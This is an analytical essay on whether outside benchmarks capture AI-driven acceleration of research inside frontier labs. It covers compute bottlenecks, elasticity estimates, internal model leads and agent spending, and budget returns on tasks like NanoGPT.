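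Part of the margin is easy to calculate. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and unreleased models follow the same trend, a model six weeks ahead of the public ones should have a time horizon about 1.3 times as long. Anthropic had Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. With a six-month lead, such as OpenAI had with GPT-4, the time horizon would be slightly more than three times as long. Outsiders usually learn the length of the lead only afterwards, but they can make a reasonable guess.

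Differences in code, tools and staff help are much harder to cover with a single margin, because their effect probably varies by task. To use invented numbers, lab conditions might add 20% to a model's time horizon for writing kernels, where the whole problem fits in one file, but multiply it by five for a month-long training project, where a colleague can catch a wrong turn in the first week. If the real effects vary nearly that much, a twofold margin would cause false alarms about kernels and false reassurance about long projects.

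The effect can also vary by model. When METR changed its testing software, GPT-4o and o3 did worse, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. That rise may be due to chance, since METR found significant differences only for the two OpenAI models. Still, if changing the software alone affects models unequally, moving from a sandbox to an entire company is unlikely to affect them all equally.

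Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, and that difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A margin of "twice the time horizon" thus represents a large improvement in ability at some points on the scale and very little at others. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that AI has no scale on which one extra unit always means the same amount of ability. If he is right, a margin of 15 percentage points on a benchmark has no fixed meaning either.

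The gap may also change over time, and it may not run in the direction that supporters of the lab baseline expect. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that companies published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap with OpenAI had grown between June and October 2026. These ratios compare different tasks and use extrapolated rather than measured time horizons, so they don't show that a model does worse with a lab's resources. But they do make it hard to believe that one stable conversion factor links a benchmark to a company's daily work.

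A tester could choose a margin large enough for the worst case. At the current rate of progress, the alarm would come two doublings, or about seven months, early with a fourfold margin, and about a year early with a tenfold margin. That might be worth it if the resulting safeguards imposed little burden. Otherwise, the company would press for a smaller margin, and the tester would have no evidence to justify refusing.

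A large margin is most useful for ruling models out. If a model would stay below the danger threshold even with its time horizon multiplied by ten, nobody needs to test it inside a lab. For a model closer to the threshold, someone has to measure the gap inside a lab for several kinds of work, and measure it again as the lab's tools change.

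## The case that bottlenecks matter more than test conditions

Even if testers measured a model's ability inside a lab perfectly, they would not know how fast the lab's research would go. Research also needs experiments, computing power to run them, good judgement about which ones to run, and time. A model that writes code ten times as fast as a person doesn't shorten a training run that takes three weeks. Supporters of the third view think these other needs determine the speed of research more than the model's ability does.

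Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a newsletter post, predicts that AI will become far better than people at coding tasks but that software will stay "largely subject to the same constraints". The research organisation Epoch AI argued that if research labor and computing power (compute) are complements, "any software-driven acceleration could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute", in a post quoted by Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a commenter who holds the bottleneck view wrote that a chain can't be "as strong as its strongest link".

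### Speeding up part of the work

The basic formula is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to science, where the slow parts include building telescopes and proving that an aircraft is safe.

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast. The rest of the work still takes 1 − p, and the faster part now takes p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the overall speed-up compared with working without AI:

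speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes half the work ten times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI does the same for nine-tenths of the work, the project goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast AI, the project would go at most 2 or 10 times as fast, because the remaining work would still take half or a tenth of the original time.

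The effect of test conditions depends on whether they change how fast a model works or how much of a project it can do. Suppose coding is half of a project, and a model does it ten times as fast as a person in a sandbox but 20 times as fast with a lab's private tools. The model codes twice as fast in the lab, but the overall speed-up only rises from 1.8 to 1.9. If lab conditions instead let the model do nine-tenths of the work at ten times human speed, the overall speed-up nearly triples. Supporters of the lab baseline should therefore care less about how fast a model does each task than about how many kinds of task it can do.

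OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that the company's researchers run more experiments and delegate increasingly complex tasks to agents, but that people still set the priorities and judge the results. METR's tests likewise found models weaker at judgement than at coding. The tasks AI does well can also have limited room for improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if kernels already run at 50% efficiency, further work can at most double their speed. Progress could then speed up briefly and slow down again.

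Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, so a more realistic calculation has to allow for changes in that mix. A lab with almost free code could use it to save on something scarcer, for instance by writing a simulation before paying for the real experiment.

### Research labor and experimental compute

Economists usually allow for them with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common version with two inputs is:

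Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the pace of progress, L is research labor by people or AI, and K is compute for experiments. L and K have equal weights here, and all three quantities start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a lab can replace one input with the other. If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labor by about σ%.

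An elasticity of 0 means the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers, so extra labor is useless without extra compute. Between 0 and 1, extra labor helps, but fixed compute puts a ceiling on the pace. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling.

Suppose labor increases tenfold while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity is 1, the formula reduces to √(L × K), and the pace rises to √10, or about 3.2, times its original level. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the pace rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8, times its original level. It can't exceed 2 times that level, however much labor is added. Amdahl's law gives the same 1.8 when half the work is done ten times as fast. The table extends the calculation to other values.

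| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labor | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | None |

Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 2.58 raises estimated research output by a factor of about two and a half when labor increases tenfold, and by a factor of more than 150 when labor increases a thousandfold. The elasticity therefore matters somewhat for a lab whose AI acts like a larger staff, but far more for one with millions of automated researchers.

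### What published estimates say

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. By measuring how strongly the companies shifted towards compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean no ceiling.

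A second version treated the scarce input as the number of experiments a lab can run at nearly the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even as compute became cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0. Depending on the version, the same data implied that extra researchers could speed up progress without limit or that they would be useless without more compute.

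The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that if the real share changed over time, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89, just low enough for a ceiling to appear, although that ceiling would be more than 300 times the starting pace. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize".

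Others borrow an elasticity from elsewhere in the economy. Epoch's post used 0.7, an estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about five times the current pace. According to Forethought, a research group, economists' estimates imply ceilings from about 2 to 100 times the current pace. But in the studies behind these estimates, the ratio of labor to capital typically changed by about a factor of two, so applying their results to a thousandfold increase in AI labor is a huge extrapolation.

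*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83. In its model, AI becomes able to do more of the tasks and also needs less compute for each one. Although the tasks are complements, 49% of the simulations produced a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster without any more chips or people. This can happen because the share of work that only people can do keeps shrinking, whereas Amdahl's law treats it as fixed. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not a probability. The model also leaves out experimental compute, so it tests whether human work is the bottleneck but not whether compute is.

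Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate from current data that AI progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model the company had in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true number further below the threshold, but they also think the gain per point has been rising. A lab below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration could still be moving faster than it would without AI, and METR tries to measure that speedup in its study of Anthropic.

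### Time and coordination

Extra compute would not remove every bottleneck. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers the owner adds, the factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because the engineers have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds. "No headcount can eliminate the time needed for these sequential steps", he writes, unless better tools let people divide the work differently.

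Each step in a training run depends on the one before. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but shortening a single run requires faster chips or new methods. Many AI researchers working together must also learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. Copies of one model can share code and logs easily, which should help, but they also have the same biases and may all pursue similar ideas.

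Trammell expects automated research to produce an explosion despite the time constraint, but he argues that forecasts of its timing have ignored the limit on how quickly labs can learn to use many AI researchers at once. Tools for coordinating agents, such as Anthropic's agent teams, could relax this limit.

### Can AI make experiments cheaper?

Forethought's main reply to the compute argument is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If AI finds a way to train a model of a given ability with half the compute, the lab can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Better software would then increase both inputs, so K would no longer be fixed.

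This reply works only if smaller experiments are informative. If researchers must test ideas at nearly the scale of the largest models, efficiency gains don't help much, because the largest models keep growing. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, while algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against a strict limit but weaker evidence against a partial one, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study in which algorithms for the initial training of language models improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements may therefore not show up in small experiments at all.

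Forethought also argues that the usual production function includes the number of workers but not how good they are. It cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that a small increase in ability could be worth more than a large increase in the number of researchers.

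Forethought thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, which would mean compute limits progress only in the later stages of an explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that software improvements compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they compress more than ten. These figures are judgements, and nobody has measured the main quantities behind them.

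### TasteVal: choosing better experiments

The commenter who compared research to a chain conceded that excellent choices of experiment could partly make up for slow experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measures how well models make those choices. It tests the experimental side of what researchers call taste: how well someone designs experiments for a given problem and draws conclusions from the results.

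They built eight open-ended tasks in areas such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences. To stop solutions leaking into training, they kept the tasks secret but published a similar one that they had decided not to use. It asks for the best 500-million-token training set from a pool of raw web text ten times as large, in nine languages. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the result. The model then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until the model has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding agent and budgets. They paid each expert to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours first, assigned at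 least two experts to every task and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

A model's score is its compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach some result and a model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $280 each on average, compared with about $9,100 for the experts. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled much more steadily, about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

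In the production function, a multiplier of 2.3 acts like 2.3 times as much experimental compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, increasing labor tenfold makes research 1.8 times as fast. Adding the multiplier raises this to 3.7 times and the ceiling from 2 to 4.6. If TasteVal's result held for a whole lab, better experiments would double the speed-up, but compute would still limit progress.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect in a lab. The test tasks have a clear score that is quick to compute, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multipliers of two older models fell by roughly half. A similar fall for Opus 5.5 would reduce the 3.7 in the example to about 2.1. But the measured drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the models because the human experts had worked with the scoring rule.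 The tests also used one chip, while a lab must coordinate experiments across many.

TasteVal also gave the model the problem, so it did not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving. A separate benchmark, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), suggests that they are still worse than people at this. It had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had judged. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

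Models also didn't produce any fundamentally new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' solutions, and it classified none as containing a component absent from the existing literature. But none of the human experts' solutions contained one either, so this result reflects the limits of what TasteVal can reveal more than a weakness of AI. A clearer weakness was a lack of statistical care. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

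TasteVal seriously weakens the claim that AI speeds up coding but leaves the need for experiments unchanged. On well-defined problems, a model can now reach an expert's result with less than half the compute. The evidence is much weaker against the broader claim that large experiments and the choice of what to study will continue to limit research. Jaffe and Sherburn's own extrapolation also depends on removing people from the process. They calculate that the improvement in taste would not make AI progress self-sustaining if a third of research spending still went to human researchers and more than about 30% went to experiments.

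### Who holds the scarce compute

If compute limits research, the bottleneck argument supports one premise of the lab baseline, that frontier labs are the most likely source of a dangerous acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and other work outside the final training of released models.

A lab can also speed up without any change in its models. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the labor makes research 1.8 times as fast. If the lab also doubles its experimental compute, research becomes 3.3 times as fast, while the model's score on any fixed test stays the same. Chan, Padarath and colleagues accept that compute bottlenecks could dampen acceleration but still consider some speed-up plausible. They recommend tracking the share of research spending that goes to compute and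 other capital instead of staff.

Bottlenecks are as much a problem for the lab baseline as for standard tests. Testing a model with a lab's tools and budget shows what it can do on the chosen tasks, but the pace of the whole lab also depends on how much compute is left for everyone else's experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs find out how much that matters by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. An easier option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

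## Unreleased models and computing budgets inside labs

A lab's staff may have a stronger model than an outside tester has, and they may spend more on running it.

### How long labs have models to themselves

OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra internally for at least six weeks before releasing it, about as long as Anthropic had Mythos Preview. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company was already running reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models on 20 July. On 1 September it announced that it would soon release Astra broadly, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and by 5 September the model was generally available. For part of those six weeks, OpenAI was working on Astra more than using it. Until 6 August, most of the computing power in its Astra experiments went to testing new safety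 and security measures.

In OpenAI's chart of spending on agents, the median researcher's spending rises from about $150 a day in June and July to about $600 a day by late August. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, guessed that the jump marked when researchers got Astra and began using it heavily. If he is right, most staff had a head start of only a few weeks.

Before Astra's release, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, called it "probably our biggest competitive advantage" in a post quoted in Liberty's *Living One Model Ahead* (2026). He said productivity had jumped so much that the company moved some of its plans forward by six months. He could see the effect first-hand, but he also had a product to promote. The plans were for launches at OpenAI's developer conference, so his statement doesn't show that Astra brought any AI research forward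 by six months.

Labs never release some of the models they use internally. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called it one of many exploratory versions that it didn't intend to release. Outside testers who examine only released models would miss a model like this.

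Internal models may also get further ahead of released ones. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post, summarises a November Axios report on debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which drew on more than two dozen sources. According to the report, many employees at both companies no longer believe they can safely release their most capable internal models, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back models, but that keeping a model internal doesn't by itself make it safe. If a company delays a release by three months while its staff keep using the model, outside testers fall three months further behind.

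Testing also takes time. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's November results, which covered Astra, four months after 20 July. At the growth rate they estimated, the best time horizon slightly more than doubles in that time. On 8 September, within days of Astra's release, OpenAI published mathematics from a next-generation model that it described as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Even a tester who finished evaluating Astra on the day it came out would have been one model behind. Liberty suggests that a lab's lead may therefore survive each release, because its staff are already using the next model when competitors get the previous one. Early access, such as METR had to Mythos 5.2, shortens the delay, but only if the company agrees to it.

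### How much stronger the internal models are

A six-week lead could matter a lot or very little. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closest to measuring this. METR randomly assigned people to either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave everyone eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular purpose. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

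The public could use both models, but the result gives an idea of what a lab gains when its staff have the newer one and everyone else has the older one. It comes from a pilot with a single, clearly scored task. If half of a project consisted of such work and the rest went no faster, Amdahl's law implies that the whole project would go about 1.3 times as fast.

Leads also vary in size. Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" from Model 2 on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. In Parekh's summary of the November story, recent advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research shocked the companies' own researchers. People who have used the unreleased models are well placed to judge them, but none of these descriptions includes a score that an outsider could compare with a public model's. The descriptions are therefore good evidence that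 a gap exists, but they don't reliably show how large it is for AI research.

Labs can't always use their best model freely. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted the model to research environments with higher security. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. These figures describe experiments on Astra more than work done with its help, but security rules can limit both. Anyone who assumed that OpenAI's researchers had unrestricted access to their best model that month would have overestimated the resources available to them.

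### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

OpenAI's September report also gives unusually detailed figures on computing budgets inside a lab. In mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time by an AI agent) for every workday of human labor, or about 25 agent-hours for each day that a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time.

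The 3.1 figure compares totals for the whole organisation, so a few very heavy users can raise it. By "researcher", OpenAI means any member of the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The data cover most but not all use of coding agents. The 90th-percentile user spent about 12 times as much as the median one, so a tester who wants to copy "lab conditions" has to decide which researcher's spending to match.

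OpenAI converted usage into dollars at the prices it charges customers. As Mink points out in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, these prices don't show what the company itself pays. But they are more useful for comparison with an outside test, because a tester would have to pay them for the same usage.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes OpenAI's November update, in which running time averaged 5.7 agent-workdays, or about 46 agent-hours, per researcher per day. This was an elevenfold increase, so it had started at about half an agent-workday. Median spending in October was $2,400 a day, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers used up to $23,000 a day. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, users at the company's 99th percentile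 regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day in June. The November average for researchers was about three-quarters of that.

Emberson estimated the growth rate of this spending from OpenAI's data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The median rose from $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, which fits that rate. A tester who matched the median researcher's budget in August, without raising it since, would have had a quarter of the median two months later.

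Running time measures activity, and 46 agent-hours can contain much less than 46 hours of useful work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic as reporting that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Companies may also count running time differently, and Pistillo and colleagues complain that each company chooses what to disclose and which metrics to use. Human attention is another limit, since a researcher who spends an entire eight-hour day checking 46 agent-hours of output has about ten minutes for each agent-hour.

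OpenAI's breakdown of the work suggests that the extra budget goes mainly to engineering and support. Code was the largest category in January, and by August technical help and monitoring of training runs had also grown notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote.

The spending figures cover inference but not the chips that run experiments, and spending on those chips may matter more for AI research. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but its supply of computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, so agents can't be the only cause of the increase.

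### How test budgets compare

Some outside tests now have large budgets. In July, METR (2026) had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model quickly. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including inference and chips, and the agent could use 32 H100s throughout. The table compares this and two earlier examples with OpenAI's figures.

| Setting | Budget |
|---|---|
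| RE-Bench, 2024 | Eight hours per human attempt, with 1–6 H100s |
| TasteVal, October 2026 | About $280 per run of Claude Opus 5.5, with up to 40 hours on one H100 |
| METR's NanoGPT runs, July 2026 | Up to $10,000 per run over five days, with 32 H100s |
| Median OpenAI researcher, August 2026 | Over $600 a day, inference only |
| 90th-percentile OpenAI researcher, August 2026 | Over $7,000 a day, inference only |
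| Median OpenAI researcher, October 2026 | $2,400 a day, inference only |

Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's runs, so inference would have cost $1,000–3,000 in a run that used the full $10,000. At October's rate, the median OpenAI researcher spends $12,000 on inference in a five-day week, 4 to 12 times as much.

But a METR run was one project, while a researcher's budget covers everything they delegate. For more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. If four agents each had their own project, the $12,000 would come to $3,000 per project, about the most that METR's agents would have spent. Spending in RE-Bench and TasteVal is far lower, but the NanoGPT runs show that a well-funded tester can roughly match what a typical researcher spends on inference for one project. An outside tester can't match a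 lab's total spending, because the lab spends at this rate across its whole research staff every day. A lab can also put a huge budget into a single problem.

### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026, OpenAI's next-generation model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Liberty quotes OpenAI as describing "on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents". The run lasted 88 hours and used about 130 billion tokens.

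The run used at most about 880,000 agent-hours, which assumes that all 10,000 agents worked for the whole 88 hours. That equals 110,000 agent-workdays, or what OpenAI's average researcher would use in about 19,000 days at November's rate. Parekh gives the top public list price as $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the run would have cost about $5.2 million, or 520 times METR's limit for one NanoGPT run. The actual cost could be quite different, since input tokens are usually cheaper and the model had no public price.

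The Navier–Stokes run was extreme because it used so many agents, each with an ordinary budget. Dividing 130 billion tokens by 10,000 agents gives about 13 million tokens each, or $520 at the same price. The median OpenAI researcher was spending more than that per day in August. Parekh describes a single research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours.

The run shows that a lab can apply a computing budget far beyond any normal test and get a major result. OpenAI also used a stronger model, so the run doesn't show how much the budget contributed. Liberty notes that credit for the solution is also in dispute. If part of the method came from other mathematicians, the run is better evidence that agents can carry out an approach at scale than that they can find one.

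### Why proofs may gain more from scale than AI research

A computer can check a formal proof cheaply and with near certainty, so a lab can afford thousands of failures. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a probability p of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, one attempt will almost certainly fail, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing a success, and 10,000 have a chance above 99.99%. But a success is only useful if someone can recognise it. If 0.1% of the 10,000 attempts were correct, someone picking one at random would still have only a 0.1% chance of picking a correct one. Real agents are also less independent than the formula assumes, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the model has no chance of solving a problem, more copies won't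 help.

AI researchers usually have to run an experiment to check an idea. Experiments in the NanoGPT contest need relatively little computing. Training took about 85 seconds on eight H100s when METR's agents started, but results vary by chance, so METR told the agents to confirm promising ideas with eight runs. Testing 10,000 ideas this way would take about 15,000 H100-hours. METR notes that researchers may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to see how a new training method affects a frontier model. Even at $1 million each, 10,000 such tests would cost $10 billion.

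Chance variation causes a second problem. When an agent tries hundreds of small changes and keeps the one with the best score, that score may just be luck. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both appeared to make progress on NanoGPT, but the improvement vanished when METR reran their final programs. Proofs don't have this problem, because a correct proof is correct however many failed attempts came before it.

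The contrast isn't absolute, because mathematicians can also make mistakes in proofs that no computer has checked. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October and, as The Rundown AI reports, withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and its consequences. METR also expects some AI research to be easy to check, such as making a trained model run more efficiently. Liberty reports that Codex, using Astra, wrote programs for OpenAI's own Jalapeño chip that ran 1.5–1.8 times as fast as experts' versions on selected components. A lab can time such programs quickly, so it could benefit from trying a great many. Scale should help least with large training runs and with choosing what to study, where a good answer is slow or hard to recognise.

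### Where returns flatten in AI research

METR gave six models one long run each on a single AI research problem, NanoGPT, and then retested the apparent improvements. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 gained essentially nothing from a larger budget. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept making progress as spending reached thousands of dollars, but each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount, so going from $4,000 to $8,000 helped about as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000. By the end of their runs, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% more efficient and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

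People's returns were steadier. METR interviewed two leading contributors to the contest and had a model estimate the work behind past records. It concluded that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human labor, so $10,000 would produce about 4%. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which people catch up with it, and estimated this at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. The figure for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120 if people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

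When an agent beats a person for $1,000, spending a second $1,000 doesn't double its gain. According to METR, this is because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and soon use them up. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of its program, mostly different combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", although he judged about 70% of their ideas good enough to accept. The two human contributors had set 25 records between them while spending only $3,000–4,000 each on chips, and one of them said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

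METR thinks its software used the chips inefficiently, so a lab could probably get the same gains for less, but it doubts that greater efficiency would have raised the final gains much. Moving from one eight-chip machine to four let the agents spend on inference about twice as fast and seemed to make their experiments slightly more ambitious. The results come from one small problem, with one run per model and no human help. Newer models have since replaced all six. People working with agents might have kept finding improvements after the agents alone had slowed down.

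Returns flattened at different budgets for different models. Extra spending did not improve GPT-5's results but did improve Opus 4.8's, so labs' two advantages over outside testers, stronger models and larger budgets, probably reinforce each other. A lab with a stronger unreleased model may get good results from a budget that would be wasted on the public one. Testers can partly check this by running the same task at several budgets. If a public model's score stops rising at $500, giving that model a lab's budget would add little. A score that is still rising at the tester's limit is only a lower bound on what a lab could achieve with the same model.

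## Whether private code, real projects and staff help raise or lower performance

The effects of private code, real projects and human colleagues are harder to predict than those of a stronger model or a bigger budget, which rarely make research go worse. An agent might learn from a lab's documentation which of two similar datasets is current, and an internal tool might let it start an experiment with a single command. But the same lab has code whose conventions aren't in the model's training data, and researchers who often can't say exactly what they want until they see it.

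Familiarity with the code also helps people. An engineer who wrote a program can often guess where a bug is before opening the file. Even if an agent does equally well in a sandbox and inside a lab, it may therefore save less time in the lab than the sandbox result suggests, because the lab's staff already work quickly on code they know.

### Experienced developers in code they know

Toner and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed developers down. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, splitting larger jobs into pieces of an hour or two. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Those tasks took about 20% longer than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 40%. The developers had expected AI to save them time.

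A few months earlier, agents had beaten experts at short time budgets in RE-Bench. The two results are compatible because the trial tested people using AI tools, not agents alone. The developers were also working on their own tasks in code they knew well, and their projects had standards that no scoring program captured. Someone predicting their productivity from RE-Bench would have expected AI tools to speed them up, but the tools slowed them down.

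The slowdown no longer holds. METR (2026) concluded that newer models materially speed up experienced developers, although it came to regard the data from its second experiment as unreliable. That experiment began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and some participants left out tasks they expected AI to speed up. Both choices remove the cases where AI helps most, so the measured speed-up is probably too small.

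Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task a misleading measure of their speed. Suppose a developer used to do three one-hour tasks in three hours, and now gives all three to agents at once and has them done after 90 minutes. Each task takes 50% longer, but the developer finishes all three in half the time.

Familiar code was therefore a handicap for AI tools in early 2025, but better models and new ways of working seem to have overcome much of it within about a year. The trial remains useful mainly as a warning that AI tools can score well on benchmarks and still lower performance in real work.

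### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published a report on agents working inside the company, including estimates of how often they finish tasks that researchers delegate to them without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

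METR's formula for time horizons allows a rough comparison of these rates with outside tests. With β set to 1 and the middle of each band as the task length, both bands give a time horizon of about 0.9 hours in March, and they give 2.6 and 3.2 hours in October. By this estimate, the time horizon inside OpenAI roughly tripled in seven months. It would have nearly quadrupled at the growth rate METR estimated for public models, so the pace of improvement looks similar.

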